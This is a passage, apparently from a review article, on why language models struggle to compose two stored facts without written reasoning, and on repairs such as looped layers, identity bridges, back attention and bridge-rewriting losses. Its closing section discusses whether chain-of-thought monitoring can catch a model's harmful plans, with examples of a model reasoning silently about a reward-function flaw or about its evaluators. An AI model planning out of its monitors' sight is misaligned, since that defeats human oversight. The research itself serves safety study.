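With all layers free to change, the model ranked the right language first every time, though it had never seen an example of the composed question. The new second hop worked less well, but its result of 1.80 was still far better than chance.

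In the two middle rows, the model recalls each new fact perfectly but can use it in only one of the two hops. A fact stored in the lower 24 layers works as a first hop, and a fact stored in the top 8 works as a second. This is direct evidence from a pretrained model for the account that Wang and colleagues inferred from small networks. Forcing the mayor fact into the top layers even improved the result on the composed question, from 1.80 to 0.50.

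To see which parts of the network do the work, Feng and colleagues computed a score for each MLP block and attention head at each token position. One score measures where the new fact is stored:

I = R(original model with only this component's weights updated) − R(original model),

where R is a measure of success such as the log-probability of the right answer. For new first hops, the highest scores were in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. For new second hops, they were in the late layers at the last token of the question. Training on "The mayor of Tokyo is" therefore leaves a usable copy of the fact at exactly the place where the composed question needs it.

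By contrast, the upper layers of the networks trained from scratch gained no such copy. One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning OLMo changed layers at every depth.

These results are a best case. Feng and colleagues found that composition appeared only at certain learning rates, and they reported the rates at which it worked most reliably. Ranking the answer among about 20 options is also a more lenient test than requiring the model to produce it.

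They also asked how pretraining could create a second hop that works on new facts. They hypothesized that a model learns to extract a fact for use in a chain when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows. If it is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored fact to extract and can only memorize the consequence.

To test this, Feng and colleagues gave each city an arbitrary animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained models on "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences in three orders, with the facts first, the consequences first, or the two mixed. They then taught the models "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the "wug" consequences. The facts-first and mixed models generalized far better than the consequences-first models, although all had learned the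 training sentences equally well. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. The consequences-first models still generalized slightly, and the researchers could not identify why.

They also took the weight change from training on consequences and added it to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. This improved the average rank of the right animal for those cities from 9.13 to 1.13, though no model had been trained on their consequences. Adding the weight change from a model trained on the consequences alone gave an average rank of 8.38. The learned change therefore contained something close to a reusable step from city to animal, along with some memorization of the original people's animals.

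Balesni and colleagues then used the mixed design in a fourth experiment. They created 17 small data sets, each with about 20 invented facts that link a fictional person to a real entity, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one data set at a time and asked questions that also required a real fact, such as the year that language first appeared.

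Averaged over 63 kinds of question, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly. It knew both facts for at most about 65 per cent of the questions, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of those, a compositionality gap of around 70 per cent. Some of the correct answers must be guesses, since picking at random among 20 possible answers gives 5 per cent. But the loss on the right answers was well below the loss on answers shuffled between questions, which would not happen if the model were only guessing. No text connects Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the history of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts.

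This result showed that the claim does not hold in general. A pretrained language model can internally combine two separately learned facts if it learned one of them in pretraining. The revised paper warns that researchers who test only invented facts may mistake an artefact of the experiment for a limit of the model.

### A bridge learned as an output

Balesni and colleagues proposed an explanation in the first version of the paper and kept it in the second. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce Hay as an output, so the hidden state only has to give the token "Hay" a high score. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", Hay is an input, and the model learns to look up the birthplace from the hidden state that this input creates. Training doesn't require the two states to be similar. In the two-hop question, the second lookup needs the input form of Hay, but the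 first lookup produces the output form.

Under this hypothesis, written reasoning works because writing the name turns the output into an input, and a shared document helps because the model can then link Russ to Showing directly. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found in their looped transformer provides some independent support. A 2026 experiment, described among the repairs below, tests the hypothesis more directly by rewriting the bridge into its input form.

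The mixed experiments are hard to reconcile with the simple form of the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B learned Scala as the output of a fact about Nadia, yet in a fair number of cases it could still combine that fact with what it already knew about Scala. In Feng and colleagues' second design, the model learned the mayor from a sentence containing "Tokyo", yet it could use the fact after recalling Tokyo from the name of a temple. So the mismatch would have to affect some entities and not others.

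A second objection is that fine-tuned facts may differ from pretrained ones, in which case the curse would be weak evidence about ordinary knowledge. Balesni and colleagues replied that their models could reason in writing with the new facts, and that the reversal curse appears in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Karmim and colleagues' models learned the invented biographies in pretraining and still failed, which also counts against the objection. Both mixed experiments worked, which would not have happened if fine-tuned facts were unusable for latent composition. Balesni and colleagues also found that learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain the difference between their invented and mixed experiments.

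Still, a model that can recall a fact may not be able to build on it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which the model can only repeat. In its test, a model learns an arbitrary association for one city (Paris goes with "crab") and may or may not extend it to a related one (Munich). How easily a linear function could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of this extension than whether the model could recall the fact. Extending an association is a different kind of inference from answering a two-hop question, but the result may help explain why a model can use one fact in a chain and not another that it recalls equally well.

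The two-hop curse may also come from how transformers store facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimated how much information transformers must store to answer two-hop questions. Its results fit the hypothesis that a network must learn each fact twice to answer directly, but not to answer with written reasoning. It also found that the network could use an invented fact freely only if the fact had appeared as the first hop of one training question and the second hop of another. The test facts about Russ and Hay appeared in neither role.

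*Dynamic Weight Grafting* suggests why one copy of a fact may not be enough. It found that fine-tuned models retrieve a new fact by two routes, one at the tokens that name the entity and one at the final position before the answer. In some cases either route was sufficient, and in others the model needed both. A two-hop question never names the bridge entity, so the model couldn't retrieve a fact about it that depends on the first route.

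The designs differ in one more way, which the contrast between invented and real facts tends to hide.

| Experiment | First hop | Bridge | Second hop | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, couples | invented | invented (Hay) | invented | chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, mixed | invented | real (Scala) | real | about 20% correct |
| Feng and colleagues, new first hop | invented | real (Tokyo) | real | average rank 0.00 |
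| Feng and colleagues, new second hop | real | real (Tokyo) | invented | average rank 1.80 |
| Feng and colleagues, "dax" and "wug" | invented | real (a city) | invented, learned through chains | works if the facts come first or mixed in |

Every success in the table has a real bridge. During pretraining, the model saw Tokyo thousands of times as both an input and an output, in many relations and probably in many chains, so its input and output forms may well have become similar. Hay, as a person, appears in only two facts, and the word already means dried grass. Balesni and colleagues said that they had no good explanation for the difference, but suggested, similarly, that a bridge may have to occur in many facts, in both roles, before a model can reason through it.

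None of these experiments taught a model two separate invented facts about a real bridge, for example that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and that Scala's mascot is a heron, without any training examples that use the second fact in a chain. If such a model could name the mascot of Nadia's favourite language, the failure with Russ and Hay would come from the unfamiliar bridge. If it couldn't, the second fact would probably need to appear in chains during training, as it does for the networks trained from scratch.

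## Repairs that test the explanations

Each explanation of the failure predicts that a particular change will fix it. If the upper layers lack the second fact, storing it there should be enough. If the fact is there but the bridge entity is represented in a form the second lookup can't use, only a change to that representation should help. Researchers have tested these predictions by sharing weights between layers, adding training examples, opening paths from late layers to early ones and rewriting single hidden states. Many of these repairs change several things at once, so the control experiments are often more informative than the main results.

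### Using the same layers twice

The most direct answer to the storage problem is a looped transformer, in which each pass starts from the output of the one before:

h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ᵏ⁾),

where f is the shared block of layers and h⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the hidden states after k passes. One copy of a fact can then serve either hop. If missing copies cause the failure, looping should let a network answer IO and OO questions without any new training data.

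Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four and last four layers of their eight-layer network, and trained it with 12.6 composed facts for every ID atomic fact. Accuracy on OOD chains had stayed at zero in the ordinary network. With shared weights it rose, though much more slowly than accuracy on ID chains.

Kohli and colleagues ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, the network never answered an OOD question correctly. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes after about 2,000 epochs and in less wall-clock time. Extra computation was not what helped, because an ordinary eight-layer network does as much computation as the two-pass network and still failed. It computed the bridge on OOD questions, according to the logit lens, but never produced the answer.

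Looping also let networks trained on short chains, for example of up to five hops, answer longer ones. Kohli and colleagues did this by running the networks for more passes at test time, but too many passes made the answers worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested a looped eight-layer network on all four types of question. They used both artificial symbols and sentences built from Wikidata facts about 100 well-connected people and the entities linked to them. They let each answer be correct for at most a fifth of the questions with the same pair of relations, so a network could not score highly by ignoring the head entity.

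| Looped network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An ordinary network scores close to zero on IO and OO questions. The looped network's exact scores are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give different figures elsewhere in the same paper, 80 per cent on OI questions and 60 per cent on OO, but the improvement is large either way. The sentences come from an unusually dense part of Wikidata, with 7.2 composed training questions for every ID fact, so the result doesn't show that looping would work as well on ordinary text.

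These results fit the storage explanation, but looping also changes the form of the bridge. When the same layers process both the name "John Lennon" and the network's internal result for the performer of "Imagine", training pushes the two towards the same format. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's state after layer 5 of a composed question with its state after layer 1 when the entity's name was the input. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the ordinary one. The success of looping therefore doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

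### Training only the upper layers

To test the storage explanation without sharing weights, Zhang and colleagues took an ordinary network after 3.5 million training steps and taught OOD facts directly to layers 6 to 8. They first collected the network's internal states after layer 5 for every entity and relation. To teach Lennon's birthplace, they would feed layer 6 the states for Lennon and "birthplace", with Liverpool as the target. They never showed the network a composed question that used an OOD fact. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially after 7,750 steps of this training, which took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

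This is strong evidence that the upper layers had lacked the facts. The method has limited practical use because it requires a list of the facts to add and a network whose internal states for each entity have already settled.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fed the ordinary input vectors for names and relations, instead of internal states, straight into layer 5. They did this after each round of normal training, and trained the upper four layers on all the single facts. The network then correctly answered nearly 100 per cent of IO questions but only about 4 per cent of OO questions. Its accuracy on OI questions fell from over 80 per cent to about 6 per cent.

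The near-perfect IO score shows that the upper layers now had the facts and could apply them to a bridge from an ID fact. The OI and OO scores are probably low because the bridge comes from an OOD fact in both cases and is not represented in the usual format. Zhang and colleagues suspected that training on single facts in two different ways had prevented these bridges from taking that format. They therefore removed the single facts from the normal training data and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately. OI accuracy rose to 25 per cent and OO accuracy to 15 per cent, while IO accuracy stayed high. OO questions need both a stored fact and a readable bridge, so supplying only the fact leaves most of them wrong.

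### Rewriting the bridge between passes

In Fu and colleagues' looped network, every fact was available in both passes, yet it answered only 8.3 per cent of OOD questions. To find out whether the form of the bridge was to blame, they changed one hidden state between the two passes and left everything else alone. The state at the first relation already pointed to a particular entity, which they read off with the unembedding step. They then blended in that entity's input vector:

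new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × input vector of the decoded entity.

With α at 0.1, OOD accuracy rose to 25.9 per cent. With α at about 0.5, accuracy on both ID and OOD questions approached 100 per cent. The intervention involved no training and added no facts, and the bridge entity came from the network's own state. Nearly all of this network's remaining failure therefore came from the form in which the bridge was represented. The result also supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a name learned as an output may not work as an input.

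Kohli and colleagues' looped network needed no such help, probably because of how the two studies chose their OOD facts. Kohli and colleagues used a random 5 per cent of the facts in a single graph, so nearly every entity in the OOD facts also serves as a bridge in some training chain. Fu and colleagues built two separate graphs of 500 entities each and trained on chains from only one of them. No entity in the other graph was ever a bridge in training, so nothing pushed the network to make its internal version of that entity resemble the input version. Fu and colleagues also trained on only two composed questions per ID fact, which may explain why even the ID score was imperfect.

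Fu and colleagues then built the blending into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which adds the decoded input vectors to the hidden states after every pass and learns how strongly to weight them. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on their multi-hop tests, both with symbols and with artificial sentences, in far fewer training steps than the plain looped network. It also reached a lower training loss than other looped transformers on real text.

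Sharing weights has another limit. The network that He and colleagues studied was also looped, but it could not use newly learned facts as second hops without much more training.

### Teaching the network that a name stands for itself

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) changed only the training data. They added examples called identity bridges, in which the input and the correct output are both the name of the same bridge entity, such as "John Lennon". The training data contained only single facts and identity bridges, with no composed questions, so every two-hop question in the test was OOD.

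Without identity bridges, the networks failed on two-hop questions. In a GPT-2-style network, Lin and colleagues copied the hidden state for a pair like "Imagine, performer" into the place of the name in "John Lennon, spouse", and the network could not produce the spouse. With identity bridges, every architecture they tried answered some two-hop questions. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when each head entity had one first-hop relation, and it fell steadily as they raised that number to nine. When they kept the identity examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. This suggests that the network learns the link separately for each entity and doesn't learn a general rule that an entity means the same thing as an output and as an input.

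To explain the effect, the paper analyses a much simpler model with one layer. Each input token has a fixed score for every possible output, and the model adds these scores and gives the output with the highest total. It can't look up Lennon and then use the result, so any correct answer must come from a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. If the world has only one relation per hop, four scores matter for this chain.

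| Input | Score for John Lennon | Score for Yoko Ono |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 1 | x |
| John Lennon | 2 | 1 |

The single facts require Lennon to score at least 1 higher than other performers for "Imagine", and Ono to score at least 1 higher than other spouses for "John Lennon". The identity bridge requires Lennon to score higher than Ono when the name "John Lennon" appears on its own, for example with a score of 2. No training example determines x.

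Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which the full table of scores has a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows are close to multiples of one another. In a world with many entities, the norm grows with the number of entities at a rate of

√(1² + x² + 2² + 1² + 2 × |1 − 2x|).

At x = 0 this is √8, or about 2.83. At x = 0.5 it reaches its minimum of 2.5, and the row for "Imagine" is half the row for "John Lennon". The solution that minimizes it therefore links the song to Yoko Ono, although no training example mentions the two together. Without the identity bridge, Lennon's score for himself can be zero. The rate is then √(4 + x²), which is lowest at x = 0, so the link never forms. Under an assumption about the form of the solution, Lin and colleagues prove that with identity bridges the model answers every composed question correctly if the world is large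 enough, and that without them it answers every one incorrectly.

This repair therefore shows that a network can pass an OOD test without doing two lookups, and Lin and colleagues call the solution a shortcut. The shortcut would also explain why accuracy falls with more relations. If each song has nine bridges, its scores are high for nine different answers. A relation's scores are the same for every song, so adding them can't pick out the right answer. GPT-2's accuracy declined in step with the simple model's. Starting training from smaller weights, or using stronger weight decay, restored much of GPT-2's accuracy. The state for "Imagine, performer" then moved close to the state for "John Lennon", which looks more like a real first hop.

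Lin and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, like "the novel was born in the city of". When a model had learned to answer a two-hop question, it usually also gave the right city a higher probability on this meaningless prompt. They also showed that OLMo checkpoints from pretraining can reliably repeat the name of a bridge entity, and concluded that pretraining supplies something like an identity bridge. The ability to copy can't be sufficient for composition, though, because Llama 3 can certainly repeat the name "Hay" but could not name the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

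### Letting early layers read late results

If the model resolves the bridge too late, another remedy is to pass it back to the early layers. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) first examined how Llama 2 7B fails on prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 cases where the head, bridge and answer were all people, the model gave the right person 52.3 per cent of the time. In 42.4 per cent of cases it gave the bridge (Mozart's mother), and in 5.3 per cent it ignored the first relation (naming Mozart's own wife).

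They trace the bridge errors to the position of "mother". The state there is the same as in the single-hop prompt, so the upper layers prepare to output "Maria". In the failed cases, the last position reads this state at around layer 28. Layers 28 to 31 can still partly compute her husband, but the copied state raises the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". This explains the common error of answering with the bridge, which happens because the bridge arrives late and is encoded as a word to output.

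Back attention adds a small attention block to an early layer. After a normal forward pass, the block lets every position in that layer attend to states from later layers. It adds the result to the early layer's input, and the rest of the network runs again. Back attention resembles back-patching, but it learns which states to bring back instead of searching for them question by question.

On an addition task, a one-layer transformer scored 83.8 per cent, a two-layer one 92.5 per cent, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8 per cent. The researchers then inserted back attention into layer 6 of four pretrained models and fine-tuned it.

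| Model | Two-hop accuracy before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

For the Mozart question, back attention learned to bring the states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the last position, as the explanation predicts. On sums of three numbers, the original LLaMA 7B scored 67.1 per cent, and adding back attention at layer 6 raised this to 93.2 per cent. The gain shrank steadily when Yu and colleagues placed it higher, where fewer layers remain to use the returned information.

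The scores are less conclusive than the pattern. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of the questions and perhaps some of the facts, so better routing may account for only part of the gain. The second run, like looping, gives the model another chance to use every stored fact. The results support the claim that the bridge entity arrives too late, but they don't rule out that the model lacks second copies of the facts.

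### Writing a fact so that the next hop can read it

A problem similar to the two-hop curse arises in knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts in a trained model without retraining it. An edit replaces the object of a triple, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *MQuAKE* that such an edit should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Their benchmark tests this with questions of two to four hops. Most of the edits are invented, and others reflect real changes between 2021 and 2023.

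Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues then applied ROME, a method that locates a fact in the MLP block of one layer and rewrites it there. The edited model recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, or 19.9 per cent with written reasoning.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a November 2026 paper by Zhiyun Shi, attributes the problem to how fine-tuning writes the new fact. The main test uses 213 two-hop MQuAKE questions in which the edit changes only the first hop. For example, one edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. The model already stores the fact that Latvian is the country's official language and only has to connect it to the new bridge.

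Shi first measured where in the network the second hop reads the bridge. Shi replaced the state at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" with the state the model has when it reads the country's name in the sentence "This is about Latvia". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked best in layers 2 to 10, where it raised accuracy on a set of test chains from 6 per cent to as much as 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when the question named the country. The benefit faded above those layers. Shi then blocked the model's access to the bridge from a given layer upwards. The model kept 99 per cent of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24, and 86 per cent when it began at layer 22. The second hop thus starts reading the bridge by the middle layers and finishes around layer 24.

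Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects the bridge in those layers. Shi measured the squared distance between the bridge's state and the model's representation of the new entity, relative to the size of that representation. At layer 24 the typical distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning, so the state had moved slightly further away. The model had learned to produce "Latvia" near its output, but the layers that look up the language mostly still received the old country.

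When Shi replaced the fine-tuned bridge state with the model's own representation of the new entity, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. Substituting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The model therefore already had the second fact and could use it.

The proposed repair, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the usual training loss:

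L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on sentences that state the new fact, and w is a weight, set to 3. The new part is

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(object)‖² / ‖e(object)‖².

Here h(description) is the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e(object) is the original model's hidden state at "Latvia" in a neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the second hop finishes reading, layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. Reducing L_read moves the description's state closer to the country's state. L_keep holds the states for three other people in place, so that the edit doesn't make the model represent everyone as Latvian. The training includes no two-hop questions.

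| Model | Its own facts, before editing | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

With LEGIBLE, the models combined the new facts more often than their own original ones. CaKE, which trains on practice questions written by another language model, scored 27 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The scoring is generous because it counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output to either of two phrasings of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects answers naming the bridge, the order on Qwen2.5-7B was the same, with LEGIBLE at 50 per cent, the model's own facts at 35 per cent and fine-tuning at 15 per cent. LEGIBLE did nearly as well on the questions, about three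 quarters of the total, that described the bridge in words it had not trained on.

Shi also tested LEGIBLE on Balesni and colleagues' data sets that link invented people to real entities. Qwen2.5-7B answered 41 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly with LEGIBLE and 11 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, barely more than the 9 per cent it answered before learning the facts. When the question named the real entity, it answered 66 per cent. Training with Balesni and colleagues' own auxiliary losses gave between 9 and 20 per cent on the same test.

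Those losses had also tried to write the bridge into the middle of the network, so the difference lies in their targets. Shi compared targets on Qwen2.5-7B with the layer and weight fixed. The representation the model forms when it reads the entity's name gave 71 per cent, compared with 22 or 23 per cent for the vector that makes the model output the name and 25 to 27 per cent for the name's input vector. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' success with input vectors, but the two networks read the bridge at different points. Fu and colleagues' second pass starts at the bottom of the network, which normally receives input vectors. The second hop in a pretrained model reads the bridge partway up, after several layers have processed the name.

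The repair also works on facts the model already knows. When Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on known first-hop facts and asked new two-hop questions about the same bridges, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57 per cent. The model's existing knowledge therefore seems to have a milder form of the same fault. However, retraining on 120 facts of one relation left the model no better at combining the other facts of that relation, so LEGIBLE makes particular facts usable without teaching a general skill. It also damages some existing knowledge. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 66 per cent of the questions it had previously answered about other subjects of the same relation, though this was better than the 42 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

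In all these experiments, the bridge is an entity the model has already learned. LEGIBLE depends on this, because its target is the model's representation of the entity and the second hop is a fact from pretraining. A model that has only just learned that Hay is a person born in Showing may have no useful representation of Hay to copy, and the fact about Hay may not be stored where the second hop needs it. Nobody has shown that this kind of repair works for Russ, Hay and Showing.

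### Four causes

The repairs point to four causes, and some bear on more than one.

| Cause | Repairs that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The second fact has no copy where the second hop needs it | Training the upper layers directly; looping |
| The bridge is in a form that the second lookup can't use | Blending in the input vector; LEGIBLE; looping |
| The bridge arrives too late | Back attention; back-patching; looping |
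| Nothing in training requires the missing piece | Identity bridges; composed training examples |

The evidence for missing copies is strongest in networks trained from scratch, but Shi's comparison with another editing method extends it to pretrained models. AlphaEdit writes a new fact into the early MLP layers at the subject's name. After these edits, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58 per cent of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, whose subject the question names, but only 9 per cent when it was the second hop, whose subject is the unnamed bridge. Fine-tuning, which changes all layers, did far better on second-hop edits, with 81 to 89 per cent correct across three models. Some of that success is probably spurious, because fine-tuning also changed the answers to more than half of the questions about other subjects of the same relation. The model may have been repeating the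 new answer whatever the subject.

A bridge state that arrives too late is hard to distinguish from one that is badly formed, because states in late layers tend to represent words ready for output. Shi's experiments come closest to separating the two faults. The right state fails if it arrives in the upper layers, and a wrong vector fails even when training places it at the right layer, so both faults occur in the same model. Back attention may succeed partly because it fixes both, since the early layers can process the returned state again before the second lookup.

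The other faults persist for lack of training pressure. Extra data can supply that pressure, but usually only for the facts it covers. The identity bridges helped in proportion to the entities they included, and the text that Karmim and colleagues added helped only the people who appeared in it. Sharing weights is the most general repair because it makes any fact the network learns for one pass available in the other, though Fu and colleagues' results on separate graphs show that it can still leave the bridge in the wrong form.

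## What two-hop tests show about reasoning in general

Several of the repairs got networks to chain facts they had never been trained to chain. This bears on two broader conclusions that two-hop failures seem to suggest. The first is that transformers don't learn general rules. The second is that a model that can't chain two facts without writing out the steps can't plan without writing out the plan, so its written reasoning will include everything important.

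### From failed chains to a missing rule

The argument against general rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network that has learned the rule of composition can chain any two facts it stores.
2. Trained transformers can use a fact as a second hop only if they practised it there.
3. So trained transformers have not learned the rule of composition.

The opening premise is a version of systematicity, the idea that whoever can combine some facts or words in a certain way can combine others of the same form. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known statement of it in 1988. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They accepted that a neural network might happen to have both abilities, but objected that nothing about being a neural network guaranteed this, whereas in people the two abilities always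 seem to occur together.

The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on artificial facts don't meet this standard. In the song example, such a network could identify the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and would have stored Lennon's birthplace, but couldn't identify where the performer of "Imagine" was born. The network's behaviour is therefore not systematic, but this could have causes other than a missing rule.

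### An earlier claim about matched fragments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, had already argued that transformers imitate rules without learning them. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. They kept training it for 60 passes through the data to see whether it would grok, but its accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

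To find out what the model had learned instead, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph. The graph for 7 × 49 runs from the digits through the partial products and carries to the answer. For every intermediate value, they counted how often the whole fragment of the graph leading up to it appeared in the training data. The fragments in correctly solved problems were much more common in training than those in failed problems. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers reduce multi-step reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", which means recognising stretches of calculation they have seen before and joining them together.

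This evidence is a correlation, and common fragments may be easier. A fragment that involves fewer digits appears more often and also gives fewer chances for error, so a model that applied the rule unreliably could produce the same pattern.

Dziri and colleagues also proved that errors accumulate. In the simplest case, where each step fails with probability ε and the model never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps correctly with probability

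(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 37 per cent. The proof applies to anything that carries out the steps imperfectly, as the researchers note, so it would also apply to a tired person doing long multiplication. A decline in accuracy on larger problems therefore doesn't show whether a model is matching fragments or applying the rule unreliably.

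The claim is now mainly of historical interest. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and "out-of-distribution" in that work meant larger problems, not stored facts that had never been used in a chain. The two-hop experiments don't repeat that work's test or confirm its explanation.

### A rule without the fact

A network can have a general procedure for chaining facts and still fail whenever its upper layers lack the second fact. On OOD questions, the upper layers of Wang and colleagues' network received the right bridge and relation but seem to have lacked the fact that connects them to the answer. The argument against general rules depends on the assumption that a fact stored somewhere in the network is available wherever the network needs it.

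The repairs support this reading for networks trained from scratch. Networks began to chain out-of-distribution facts when Zhang and colleagues taught those facts to the upper layers, and also when Fu and colleagues rewrote the bridge between passes. Neither repair showed the network which head entity goes with which answer, so a network that stored only those pairings should not have improved.

The claim about practice is also too broad. It holds well for standard transformers trained from scratch on chains of artificial facts. But Feng and colleagues taught a pretrained model about an invented mayor of Tokyo, and it could use that fact as a second hop even though the fact had never appeared in a chain during training. Its pretraining data probably included many sentences that chained other facts about Tokyo or other mayors.

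There is also evidence for the opposite reading, that a model holds only associations between particular entities. None of the composed text that Karmim and colleagues added helped with people the text left out. Shortcuts like the one Lin and colleagues found can also let a network pass a two-hop test without having learned the rule, and a network that has learned the rule can still fail.

Accuracy alone can't separate the two readings, but they predict different results when an experimenter intervenes.

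| Intervention or observation | The rule exists but can't reach the fact | Only associations between particular entities exist |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing fact where the second lookup reads it, with no practice chains | Chains that need the fact start to work | Chains still fail |
| Replace the bridge inside the network | The answer follows the new bridge | The answer stays with the head entity |
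| Change one fact in the second store | Every chain through that fact changes | Chains keep their old answers |
| Compare the questions that fail | Failures cluster by second-hop fact | Failures vary with the pair of head and answer |

A positive result in the first row is stronger evidence than a negative one, because a negative result can also occur when the bridge is in the wrong form. That probably happened when Zhang and colleagues repaired IO questions but not OO ones. A fair test has to supply both the fact and a usable bridge.

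On artificial facts, the results so far favour the view that models learn a rule for combining facts. When experimenters replaced the bridge, the answers changed to match, even when they also changed the second relation. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the failures were concentrated on facts that never appeared as the second hop in training. Karmim and colleagues' results fit either reading, because their held-out people had no practice in either hop. Storing a held-out person's facts in the upper layers, with the bridge in a usable form, would test the two readings directly. Large pretrained models seem most likely to use a mixture, since Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route and a shortcut active on the same prompt.

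Even on the favourable reading, the rule a network learns is narrower than the textbook rule. It works for any bridge entity and relation stored for the second hop, but an ordinary network learns it only for a particular number of hops and at particular depths.

### From silent facts to silent plans

The other argument concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning for signs that it intends something harmful. It needs more steps:

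1. Models can't chain two stored facts without writing the bridge.
2. Planning takes at least as much silent chaining as a two-hop question does.
3. So models can't plan without writing the plan down.
4. What a model has to write down, a reader can see and understand.
5. So a model's written reasoning shows what matters.

The opening claim is out of date. Gemini 3 Pro answered most of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, and GPT-6 Astra later managed longer chains.

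The comparison between trivia and planning is weaker still, and Balesni and colleagues were among those who said so. They chose two-hop questions because the skill is so basic that if models fundamentally lacked it, many complex tasks would also have to involve written reasoning. But they pointed out that safety researchers worry about a different kind of reasoning, such as a model reasoning about a flaw in the reward function that trains it, or about how its developers evaluate it. Most of the relevant facts might then be in the prompt, or much more prominent in the weights than a little-known person's birthplace, so the model would not have to retrieve a series of obscure facts.

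This mattered in their own experiments, where Llama 3 8B did better when the invented facts were in its prompt. They also warned that their training data might contain too few composed facts to teach a model to chain facts without writing out the steps, though it is unclear whether pretraining data contains enough either.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to rely on monitoring a model's reasoning may have to move beyond two-hop questions. They recommend end-to-end tests, in which a model attempts a complete task while another model reads its reasoning. These tests measure whether monitoring catches misbehaviour, while scores on two-hop questions give only indirect evidence of this.

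### Planning with every fact in view

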